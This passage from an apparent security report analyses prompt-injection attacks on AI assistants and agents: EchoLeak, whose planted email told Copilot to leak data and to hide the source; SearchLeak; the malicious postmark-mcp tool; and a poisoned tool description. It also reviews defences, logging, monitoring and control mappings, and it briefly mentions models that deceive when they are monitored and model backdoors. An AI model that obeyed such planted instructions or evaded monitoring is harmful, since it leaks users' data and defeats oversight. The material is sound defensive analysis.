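- Copilot normally cited its sources, which might have alerted the employee to the strange email. The email told the model not to mention it.

The classifier was in the right place but did not work well enough. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of realistic training examples. The link filter and the list of approved sites checked the wrong property. The filter checked how a link was written and the browser checked which site it was contacting, but the danger depended on where the data would end up.

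Copilot had no control to stop an outsider's email from influencing what it did with internal files, a failure that Aim calls an "LLM scope violation". Ordinary access control could not prevent this, because Copilot had the employee's permissions and used only files that the employee was allowed to read.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches every step of the attack to at least one control in SP 800-53, including input validation, least privilege, information flow control and boundary protection. The catalogue's discussion of input validation includes a warning that a program may mistake content for commands. The attack worked even though, by this mapping, the catalogue covered every step.

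### The repair, and a similar leak a year later

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and then finished the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a repair. He said Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and teach them about the flaw because it was so new.

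Microsoft has given few details of the fix. Reddy and Gujral write that the company now removes some kinds of links and images from incoming outside content, and reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of outside messages. They relied on public information and did not test the fixed product.

Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the problem before any customers were affected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company's advisory also ruled out attacks in the wild. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the public record, in which CISA lists exploitation as "none". These statements probably aren't independent, since Microsoft runs the service and holds the logs needed to check them. Customers had certainly been exposed to the attack, and as far as Aim knew, administrators had no setting that could have prevented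 it.

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another leak in Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how an attacker could combine prompt injection with two conventional web flaws to steal emails, files and login codes, this time after the victim clicked once. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) states that the company had fully mitigated the flaw and that nobody had exploited it.

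The list of approved sites had failed again. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports that the attackers used Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as their relay. Bing was already on the list that Aim published in 2025, so Microsoft seems to have closed the relay that Aim reported without removing the general weakness. Yet Microsoft (2025) had said its policy protected against the whole class of a reported flaw, including variants.

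### The comparison with SQL injection

Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to a database. Suppose a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in a search box. A visitor who types SQL instead of a search term may get the database to run it, and can then read or change other people's records.

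Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text purely as a value, whatever it contains.

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because language models have no equivalent of this separation. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one series of tokens, and uses them all to predict the next token. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that instruction because nothing inside it marks the recruiter's words as commands and the candidate's as data. Developers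 can train a model to give priority to some text, or label the rest as data, but these methods only teach it a distinction that its design does not enforce.

He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He prefers to treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its special privileges. An organisation should therefore expect some risk to remain and limit the damage an attacker could do. If it cannot accept that risk, it may have to do the task without a language model.

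EchoLeak's CVE record still classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise "special elements", meaning characters or words that a program interprets as commands. That description fits SQL injection, in which a misplaced quotation mark can end a piece of data and begin a command. But the instructions in the EchoLeak email were written in ordinary business English, with no special characters to remove.

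### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

One reply to the NCSC argument is that the model does not have to enforce the boundary between instructions and data. Parameterised queries work because the program sends commands and data to the database separately. Developers could similarly use ordinary software to ensure that only the user's request determines which actions an assistant takes. The model might still mistake data for instructions, but the mistake could not trigger an action.

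David C agrees with much of this. He recommends safeguards outside the model and likes a rule that came from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. An outsider has no right to read a company's files, so under this rule Copilot could not have combined the EchoLeak email with internal documents. But the rule would also prevent Copilot from comparing a supplier's emailed offer with the company's budget for an employee, and much of the assistant's usefulness comes from combining information in this way.

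The reply also works better for actions than for answers. Unlike a database, which can store a visitor's text without interpreting it, a model cannot summarise a document without letting the document influence the summary. A CV with hidden instructions could still get an undeserved score from a model that has no tools. The software also cannot simply ignore every instruction in a document, because sometimes the user wants the model to follow them, as with a colleague's list of tasks.

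The NCSC argument therefore holds for models and the accuracy of their answers. It is less discouraging about actions, because developers who accept some loss of usefulness can guarantee that untrusted text will not trigger certain actions.

### Filters and trained resistance

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Its injection classifier, Prompt Shields, is probabilistic. Microsoft trains it on known attacks in several languages and updates it as new ones appear.

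Spotlighting, another of Microsoft's probabilistic defences, helps a model recognise untrusted text. The software might put random markers around the text, insert a special symbol between its words, or convert it into a code that the model can read. It then tells the model not to obey any instructions in that text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reported that this reduced the success rate of attacks from more than 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

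Such results are little evidence of how well a defence works against an attacker who knows it and keeps trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, including spotlighting, and defeated most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

Some developers now publish results for repeated attempts. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests, gives results against an automated attacker that adapted its injections. None of the attacks succeeded in coding tasks. When the model operated a computer through its screen without Anthropic's extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6 per cent of the test scenarios without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

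These figures show that resistance depends heavily on the task. If every attempt in every scenario had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in about 98 per cent of scenarios within 20 attempts. The rates after 200 attempts are consistent with 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the benefit of the safeguards may rest on only a few scenarios. Anthropic has released several newer models since, and their rates may be lower.

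An attacker can try many times because emails cost almost nothing to send. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of injections and the attacker sends 100 different versions. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A defender who logs failed tool calls may notice the earlier attempts, but an attack like EchoLeak may not produce any failed calls.

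A stricter filter would also block legitimate emails, because the EchoLeak email resembled routine requests from colleagues and clients to collect information or keep a matter confidential. David C is particularly wary of filters that match known phrases, because an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways.

Even so, vendors continue to add filters. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a new one that examines email. Attackers often hide their instructions in text that Copilot can read but the recipient cannot see. Hidden text is a useful warning sign because honest senders seldom have a reason to use it, but it would be absent from an attack written in visible text, as Aim's was.

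Filters are still worth having because they stop careless attackers and make skilled ones work harder. But Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that limit the damage.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, enforces the boundary outside the model. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read the latest email from a printing company and send the company's brochure to the address it gives. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

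1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address, fetches the brochure and sends it.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the address. This model has no tools, so it cannot send or fetch anything itself.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a security policy before every tool call.

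If the email also asks for the payroll file, the program won't fetch it because it has no step for doing so. The attacker could instead supply a false address for the brochure, and the program would try to send it there, so fixing the plan in advance is not enough. The interpreter can still block the message if the policy allows the brochure to go only to approved recipients. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out, the protection comes from both separating the plan from the data and tracking where the data goes.

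Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as handling email, making payments and booking travel while attackers try to inject instructions. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

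Developers have to do some of the work. The privileged model writes its program before it sees any results, so it needs to know what form they will take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the system to several cooperating agents, found that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information. The researchers had to add it to get reasonable performance, but they consider this a modest task that developers need to do only once per set of tools. Someone also has to write the security policies, and if these require the user's approval too often, the user may start approving everything without reading it.

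CaMeL's guarantee covers actions and data flows, but not the accuracy of the quarantined model's output. A malicious email could still cause that model to produce a false summary of it.

### Simpler design patterns

Many applications don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences.

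| Pattern | Restriction | Remaining weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It cannot respond to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Injected text can still change what it writes in an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a limited answer | A document can still falsify the answer about itself |
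| Dual model | One model has tools; another, without tools, reads the untrusted text | The second model can still return false information |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Developers must describe the tools in detail |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | It does not stop injections in retrieved documents |

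The map-reduce pattern would suit the NCSC's recruiter. If a separate copy of the model scores each CV, a hidden instruction in one CV can raise that candidate's score but not lower anyone else's. The recruiter would then need to read only the highest-scoring CVs to find the hidden instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss such trade-offs in ten case studies, but do not measure how many tasks each pattern would rule out.

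General assistants are harder to restrict because their users can ask for almost anything. In 2025 Microsoft described design patterns and FIDES, its system for tracking data flow, as research towards future defences. For its products it relied on filters, access restrictions, blocks on known ways of sending data out, and user consent. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to send it.

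Consent prompts would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left when the browser loaded an image, and nobody had thought to ask the user about that. A version of Copilot built like CaMeL could have had the same gap unless its designers had written a policy that treats displaying an image from an outside site as sending data to that site.

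## Hijacked agents and what monitoring has to record

Microsoft says it fixed EchoLeak before the flaw affected any customers. But in September 2025, a free tool called postmark-mcp secretly sent a stranger a copy of every email that its users' AI agents (language models that act through tools) sent through it.

### The postmark-mcp package

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A developer connects the agent to an MCP server, a program that describes its tools to the model in ordinary language and carries out the model's requests. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a study of more than 177,000 MCP tools, which found that the share that could change something, rather than only read data, rose from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026.

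Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. It kept the code for its MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, so someone else did. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the impostor copied Postmark's code and released 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an outside address in the blind copy (BCC) field of every email. Postmark gave the same account and said it had nothing to do with the package.

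Koi describes a tool that can earn its users' trust over months before turning malicious, but this package seems to have turned much sooner. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, and puts total downloads at 1,643. Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and so guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were reaching the attacker. The true figures may be much lower, because one organisation can download a package many times.

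The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept forwarding their users' email. A public database of malicious packages listed the package on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

### What ordinary logs would have contained

Neither Koi nor Postmark published a victim's logs, but the attack was simple enough to work out roughly what they would have contained:

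- **The agent's log** would show a request to send an email, with the intended recipient and text, and a reply reporting success. The MCP server added the extra address after it received the request.
- **Security software on the computer** would show a program that the developer had chosen to install, connecting to the email service it was meant to use.
- **Network monitoring** would show an encrypted connection to Postmark. Postmark's own servers delivered the blind copies, so the victim's network had no contact with the attacker's.
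- **Postmark's delivery log** would show the extra recipient. The request carried the customer's valid key, and blind copies are an ordinary feature of email.

Only the delivery log contained the evidence, so Koi and Postmark both told users to search their email logs. Until then, users had little reason to check them.

Koi also says that MCP servers tend to be missing from company software inventories, and that they bypass data-loss prevention and email gateways. Koi sells a product meant to fill these gaps, but its claim about email gateways is plausible here, since email sent through Postmark doesn't have to pass through a company's own mail server.

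A vulnerability scanner would not have helped either. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) lists no CVE number. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a scan of the later version 1.0.18, reports malware but no known vulnerabilities. Both results are correct, because the code had no flaw and did what its author intended. The package would also have passed a hash check, as would poisoned training data that nobody has changed since collection. Staying on version 1.0.15 would have kept the malicious line out only until the next upgrade.

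### A poisoned tool description

An attacker can also hijack an agent by changing a tool's description. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a finance agent that checks suppliers' bank details with an outside service. Someone at the service adds hidden instructions to the tool's description. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the model follows those instructions, collects thirty unpaid invoices and attaches a summary to its next query. The summary reaches the attacker, while the analyst sees a normal answer. Microsoft says that attackers used such techniques against business agents in 2026, but it names no victim.

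Each step looks normal by itself. The finance team had approved the tool, the agent searched the company's records with the analyst's own permissions, and the query went to a server on the approved list. Microsoft warns that default settings may not raise an alert. As with EchoLeak, access controls would not help, because the account was allowed to take every action. The combination is suspicious, because a question about one supplier does not require thirty invoices.

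To notice that, an investigator has to connect the analyst's question with the tool's description and the contents of the query. This requires more telemetry (the records a system produces for monitoring) than a list of logins and network connections.

### Which records to keep, and what the standards cover

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording how a request moves through software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define common names for the records an agent produces. The table shows how six kinds of record would help in Microsoft's example and how far the standard covers them.

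| Record | What it would show | OpenTelemetry coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each text | The instructions came from a tool's description | Partial; tool descriptions are off by default |
| Prompt | The analyst asked about one supplier | Optional |
| Tool call with its arguments | The query contained a summary of invoices | Fields exist, but recording the content is optional |
| Identity the agent acted for | The agent used this analyst's permissions | Names the agent, but not who authorised it |
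| Output | The analyst received a normal answer | Optional |
| Model version | Whether a model update could explain the behaviour | Recommended, where available |

OpenTelemetry advises against recording tool descriptions by default because they can be large, but the attacker Microsoft described hid the instructions there. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out the gap in identity. It argues that the standard suits a developer looking for a bug better than an auditor who needs to know who allowed the agent to act and within what limits.

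Even with all six records, the organisation would not have detected the postmark-mcp attack, because the agent's request and the tool's reply both looked normal. To work out which emails the attacker had received, it would also have needed the email service's record of what the tool actually did and a record of each MCP server's version.

OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions "Development", so the field names can change. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. An alert rule that searches for the old name would not match the new records. OpenTelemetry also says existing software should not switch formats by default, so a company may have records in both formats at once. TrueFoundry reports that the conventions have since moved to their own repository but are still in development.

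Security teams often use a different format, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), to combine logs from many products. According to AWS, version 1.8.0 (released on 16 March 2026) added fields for AI models, token counts and the role of each participant in an exchange. In lmodel, a machine-readable copy of the schema, the new fields also cover the session and the protocol, such as MCP. But Tenzir's *AI Operation* lists only the model as recommended and the rest of this context as optional.

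It is less clear where OCSF puts a tool call's arguments. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* says versions 1.5 to 1.7 help investigators trace an assistant's tool calls step by step. However, an example in *Extend OCSF*, guidance from the security non-profit OWASP, stores the tool's name and arguments under "unmapped", the part of a record for data without a standard field. The example appears to use an early version of OCSF, so a newer one may have a better place for them. Until products use the same place, a rule written for one product's logs may not work on another's.

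### NIST on monitoring after release

In March 2026 NIST published a report on the wider problem. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
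- operations: whether the service stays available and consistent
- human factors: how people and the system affect each other
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and controls
- large-scale impacts: its wider effects on people

The report collects problems and open questions rather than setting requirements, so an organisation cannot use it as a list of controls. Its most basic finding is that people who run AI systems lack trusted guidelines for monitoring them. Workshop participants were often unsure what to measure or what to do after finding something unusual. One asked for a common layer to make security monitoring work across providers.

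Two of the operational problems particularly affect agents. Logs are scattered across the many systems an agent uses, and delays between those systems make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. Agent identifiers are also not yet standard, which makes it harder to follow an agent from one service to the next. The only barrier the report lists specifically under security is models that behave deceptively when they detect monitoring. It lists problems that would matter more after an attack by an outsider, such as unclear rules for reporting incidents, among the challenges that all six categories share.

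### What customers of a hosted model cannot see

A company that uses a model through a provider's interface can record what it sends and receives. It usually cannot see the model's full reasoning, and it may not learn that the provider has changed the model but kept its name. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model a customer requested and the model that answered, but in practice the second depends on what the provider reports. The recorded provider name may also be wrong when one company resells another's model.

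Customers see even less when they buy a finished assistant, because the vendor assembles the prompt and, as in the EchoLeak case, holds the logs. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that they could not see what outside applications would do with their data. They also mentioned employees who use AI services through personal accounts. The employer may then have no record at all.

Rao and colleagues note that a model's developer does not know how people are using it unless the company that deploys it monitors that use and shares what it learns. The provider of a model connected to postmark-mcp could have seen a normal request to send an email, but not the extra recipient.

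### Privacy and storage costs

OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts and outputs optional, partly because they are likely to contain personal data. If an agent handles a company's email, a complete log of its work duplicates much of that email, which a thief could then steal from the log. Removing names does not fully protect users, because Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activities can help identify its user. Investigators need those same details. Privacy law and promises to customers may also prevent a company from sharing its logs with the tool's maker or the model's provider, even when each of the three holds a different part of the evidence.

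How much storage the logs need depends on how an agent works. A service that handles a million requests a day, each with about 20 kilobytes of text (very roughly 5,000 tokens), would log 20 gigabytes a day, or about 7.3 terabytes a year, which is manageable. But an agent typically sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If a task takes ten steps and each adds the same amount of text, recording every prompt in full stores 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of text, although only 10 are new. Software can avoid this duplication by storing each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards.

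An organisation can also shorten long messages or delete old ones, but either may destroy the evidence. Shortening a long document could remove the hidden instruction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which a malicious document enters an agent's long-term memory and influences its behaviour weeks later. A company that deletes prompts after 14 days might still have a record of the harmful action but not of the text that caused it.

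A reasonable compromise is to keep a brief record of every request, with the tool, the destination and the amount of data, and to save the full text only for actions that could do serious harm. This would have worked for the finance agent if the company had classed access to invoices as such an action, since sending an email might not have qualified.

### How many alerts would be false

More telemetry is useful only if someone can find the attacks in it. Suppose that 10 of a million daily requests are attacks, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless requests. These figures are illustrative, but the detector would be a good one by the standards of the field. On an average day it would produce:

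- true alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only about one alert in 530 would be real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than 400 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 52 people. Most organisations would stop checking long before they assigned that many people to it.

Catching more attacks would hardly change the result, because a detector that caught all 10 would add only half a true alert a day. The false-positive rate matters far more. For half of the alerts to be real, there could be only 9.5 false alerts a day, a rate of 9.5 ÷ 999,990, or about 0.001 per cent. That is one false alert in roughly 105,000 harmless requests, a rate more than 500 times lower than the original detector's.

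Raising an alert only when two different detectors agree would lower the rate of false alerts. If their mistakes were independent, they would both flag 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025 per cent, of harmless requests. That would produce about 25 false alerts and 9 true ones a day, so about a quarter of alerts would be true. Real detectors would do worse, because they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a security newsletter that quotes a malicious instruction might set off both.

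Judging whole tasks instead of single requests also helps. At 20 requests per task, there would be 50,000 tasks a day, and a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent would produce about 250 false alerts. The detector would have more context, such as the mismatch between the analyst's question and the thirty invoices.

Exact comparisons can do better than either method, but each works against only one kind of attack. An organisation could compare the recipients in an agent's request with those in the email service's log, and raise an alert if they differ. This would have caught postmark-mcp on the first email. Most false alarms would come from addresses the organisation adds deliberately, such as an archive, which it could list in advance.

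An organisation can check tool descriptions in much the same way. Acharya and Gupta propose storing a hash of each description when someone approves the tool and comparing it with the current description before every use. The number of alerts then depends on how often descriptions change, not on the number of requests. Microsoft recommends reviewing such changes as carefully as changes to the agent's own instructions. Checking descriptions would expose the poisoned one in Microsoft's example, but it would have missed postmark-mcp, where by Koi's account the only change was the line that added the blind copy. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that a tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same.

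False positives do more harm when a control blocks actions instead of raising alerts. Microsoft (2026) describes a feature of its Defender security software that examines each tool call before an agent built with Copilot Studio can carry it out. This could stop the theft of the invoices, whereas an alert might arrive after the data had gone. But at a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, a service with a million requests a day would refuse about 5,000 legitimate ones. Microsoft also recommends asking a person to approve actions with serious consequences, which avoids outright refusals but gives people more decisions to make.

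### Two reviews of defences for agents

Two reviews from 2026 estimate how many attacks on agents have any defence. Acharya and Gupta listed 23 ways to attack agents that use MCP and compared them with 12 defences. No single defence covered more than 34 per cent of the list, or about eight attacks. MCPSecBench reached that figure, but it is a benchmark for testing systems and doesn't itself protect them. Several other entries are general guidance. Among the tools that examine an agent's traffic, a filter called MCP-Guard covered the most, at 30 per cent.

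The postmark-mcp attack combined two items on the list: a server that impersonates a trusted one and a tool that changes after its user has approved it. Existing defences against such changes rely on locking a tool to one version. Leaks between servers, in which data from one tool reaches another, were the least defended category. Acharya and Gupta propose a four-layer design that they say would cover 91 per cent of the list, but they have not built it and describe the figure as theoretical.

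Chu looked for attacks that no published defence addresses. The survey sorts 116 papers into a grid with seven rows for the parts of an agent system, such as its memory and its tools, and four columns for how an attack develops over time. Seven of the 28 cells contain no defence, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. The other four may lack defences because nobody has found an attack of that kind. Two of the cells without defences concern the wider supply of tools and components, which includes malicious MCP servers. One covers attacks that build up over several sessions, and the other covers attacks that are hidden in a model's weights or have no single malicious input.

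Only 18 of the 116 papers are about defences, and Chu assigned all the papers to cells without a second person to check. The search also left out most company advisories and talks at hacker conferences, so a commercial product could already address some of the seven cells.

The two results are compatible because a set of narrow defences can cover most attacks together even if none covers more than a third alone. Both reviews count what a defence is meant to address. Acharya and Gupta matched descriptions of defences to attacks, and Chu counted a cell as defended if at least one paper proposed a defence for it. Neither review ran any attacks, so their figures don't show how well the defences work.

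Acharya and Gupta cite some test results. MCPSecBench found that current protections succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time on average. MCP-Guard did much better in its own developers' tests, with 89.63 per cent accuracy. But if it made mistakes equally often on harmful and harmless requests, a service with a million requests a day would get more than 100,000 false alerts daily.

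## Mapping attacks to the US federal control catalogue

The two reviews of defences for agents compared attacks with defences on paper. An organisation can do the same with SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, by listing the controls that should prevent or detect each attack. MITRE published such a mapping for AI systems in 2025, and NIST is developing another. The two mappings use the same catalogue but differ on which controls matter, and neither is based on tests of whether the controls work.

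### What a mapping can show

To build a mapping, an analyst chooses a list of attacks, decides which controls are relevant to each, and marks which of those are in the baseline the organisation already follows. A thorough analyst also records the residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

If an attack in the finished table has no control beside it, the catalogue may need a new control. If the only relevant controls are outside the baseline, many organisations probably lack them. If one control appears beside many attacks, any weakness in it affects the defence against all of them.

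Whether a control is relevant to an attack is a matter of judgement. A control can be relevant without stopping the attack, so a mapping measures coverage, not effectiveness.

### MITRE's SAFE-AI

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, crossed 40 threats with four parts of an AI system:

- the environment, meaning the network, computing and storage
- the platform, meaning the operating system, the application and the AI software
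- the models
- the data used to train and tune the models

Each cell of the resulting table lists the SP 800-53 controls that apply to one threat in one part of the system. For each threat, the MITRE team also describes the concern, the residual risk and a related attack technique, usually from MITRE ATLAS. Some of the threats, such as biased data and inadequate backups, do not involve an attacker.

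The table is for people who secure and assess federal systems. US agencies generally follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process, and SAFE-AI adds to three of the steps: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. NIST had not yet published controls for AI systems, and Kressel and colleagues wanted to give assessors something they could use within their existing process.

They identify 100 controls that AI may affect, and recommend that agencies include all of them in their security plans for AI systems. According to their table, 78 belong to the moderate baseline, 7 only to the high baseline and 15 to none. The last group includes provenance records and "tainting", which here means marking a model so that its owner can tell whether someone has stolen it.

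The residual risk column is unusually frank for a compliance document. The entry for evasion states that "carefully crafted malicious input is difficult to prevent," and the entry for model poisoning states that attacks may go unnoticed even with vigilant monitoring and testing. An official who has to approve a system can therefore see roughly what risk they would be accepting, but the column doesn't estimate how large that risk is.

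SAFE-AI may have started with one agency's needs, since one row refers to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, and another to a Google product that reads documents. Other organisations will probably need to adapt it.

### One control for model poisoning

The model poisoning row covers changes to a model's code, training objective, parameters or training data. The recommendations are to restrict access to models and data, test continually, and record what normal data and performance look like. But the row lists only one control, SR-03, which concerns supply chain processes. It appears under models, and the other three cells are empty.

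This is probably an oversight, because SP 800-53 has controls for access, testing and baseline configurations, and Kressel and colleagues use them in other rows. But an agency that selected its controls from this row alone would miss three measures that it recommends.

SAFE-AI's version of SR-03 is also a weak defence. An appendix lists questions for assessors to ask about each control. For SR-03 and models, they ask how the organisation tracks the chain of custody, meaning who has held the model and when. A supplier could have perfect custody records for a model it had unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned web pages.

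NIST's mapping of the same threat is much longer. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, presented for a webinar, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) gave a "notional example" of 11 controls for model poisoning and indicated that the list was incomplete. It includes SR-03, but also least privilege, configuration control, system monitoring, integrity checks and input validation.

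The longer list would add less protection than its length suggests. According to SAFE-AI's table, nine of the 11 controls are in the moderate baseline, so an agency that follows that baseline should already have them. Several, such as least privilege and protection of stored information, guard against someone who breaks in to change the model, but they would not stop an attacker who publishes poisoned pages and waits for the developer to collect them.

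Even within SAFE-AI, the number of controls for an attack depends partly on how the analyst divided up the attacks. The experiment in which 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor fits three of its rows: model poisoning, which has one control; data poisoning, which has six different ones; and "backdoor and malware insertion", which has 17.

### Prompt attacks under insecure deserialisation

Deserialisation means rebuilding an object from stored data, as Python does when it loads a pickle file. It is insecure if the data can make the computer run an attacker's code. SAFE-AI has a row for insecure deserialisation, but the row's main example is a different threat, the prompt attacks that some language models are vulnerable to. The row lists input validation (SI-10) under the platform, the models and the data, and protection against denial of service under the platform.

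One reason to group the two attacks together is that in both, a system treats an outsider's material as commands. But they need different defences, because an organisation can refuse to load pickle files, while a language model has to accept ordinary sentences, which may include malicious instructions.

The row is not much help against malicious model files either. It doesn't mention them, and it omits the controls for malicious-code protection and signed components, which SAFE-AI lists for other threats.

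Prompt injection also has two rows of its own, one for direct and one for indirect attacks. The indirect row lists six controls, all under the platform. Besides input validation, they include least privilege, monitoring and the review of audit records, which can limit or reveal the damage after an injection succeeds. An agency that found only the deserialisation row would rely almost entirely on keeping malicious text out.

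One of SAFE-AI's questions for assessors, under SI-10, is which input validation checks the platform uses to prevent indirect prompt injection. The sample answer is a sentence with a blank for the checks. Either a short list of banned phrases or a system like CaMeL could fill the blank, and SAFE-AI gives the assessor no standard for distinguishing between them.

### Why a filled cell may still hide a gap

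SAFE-AI lists at least one control for each of its 40 threats. An agency that had implemented only the moderate baseline would already have at least one of the listed controls for 39 of them. The exception is physical breaches, whose only listed control belongs to the high baseline.

The following table counts the different controls that SAFE-AI lists for five of the threats. The last column gives a relevant measure that is missing from the row but appears elsewhere in the document.

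| Threat | Controls | In moderate baseline | Relevant measure found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | 1 | Adversarial training, in the questions on integrity (SI-07) |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 6 | Provenance records, under supply chain threats |
| Model exposure | 15 | 13 | Monitoring accounts for unusual use, under evasion |
| Indirect prompt injection | 6 | 6 | Control of information flow, under disclosure of sensitive information |
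| Insecure deserialisation | 2 | 2 | Malicious-code protection, under backdoors |

Input validation is the only control in the moderate baseline that applies to evasion. The altered files that fooled Cylance's scanner were valid programs, so this control would have let them through.

Model exposure, which includes copying a model, looks far better protected, with 15 controls across all four parts of the system. But most of them protect files, connections and memory from people who lack permission, and the companies accused of distilling Claude sent questions through an interface meant for customers. The row's threat description does not cover this route, although its residual risk entry says that authorised use may expose information about a model. Two other rows describe threats closer to this route. In the row on insecure APIs, attackers may use legitimate access to learn how a model is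 built and behaves, and in the row on publicly available services, they learn about a model by using the product. The model exposure row includes event logging, which would record the questions, but someone would still have to link the accounts that sent them.

The last column suggests that agencies should use SAFE-AI's list of 100 controls as a whole instead of looking up one threat at a time. For example, both prompt injection rows omit control of information flow, the catalogue's closest match to what CaMeL does. An agency that worked through the whole list would still consider it.

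Input validation (SI-10) appears in nine of the 40 rows, including those for evasion, data poisoning and both kinds of prompt injection. One question for assessing this control is how the organisation checks that nobody has tampered with its training data. According to the model answer, a reply "should include things like hashes". Hashes would not reveal data that an attacker had poisoned before the developer collected it, but an assessor who followed the guidance would still record the control as satisfied.

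The questions on system monitoring (SI-04) are better. One is how the organisation knows that nobody poisoned its data before it acquired them. This is the right question, but its answer is again blank. Another answer describes how to detect a poisoned model by building a test set with human-verified answers, comparing the model's results with them and investigating any differences. This could catch poisoning that reduces the model's accuracy, but it would probably miss a backdoor unless the test set happened to contain the trigger.

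Blanks have some value, because an organisation that cannot think of anything to write in one has found a gap it might not otherwise have looked for. The danger is that it will instead write down whatever it already has.

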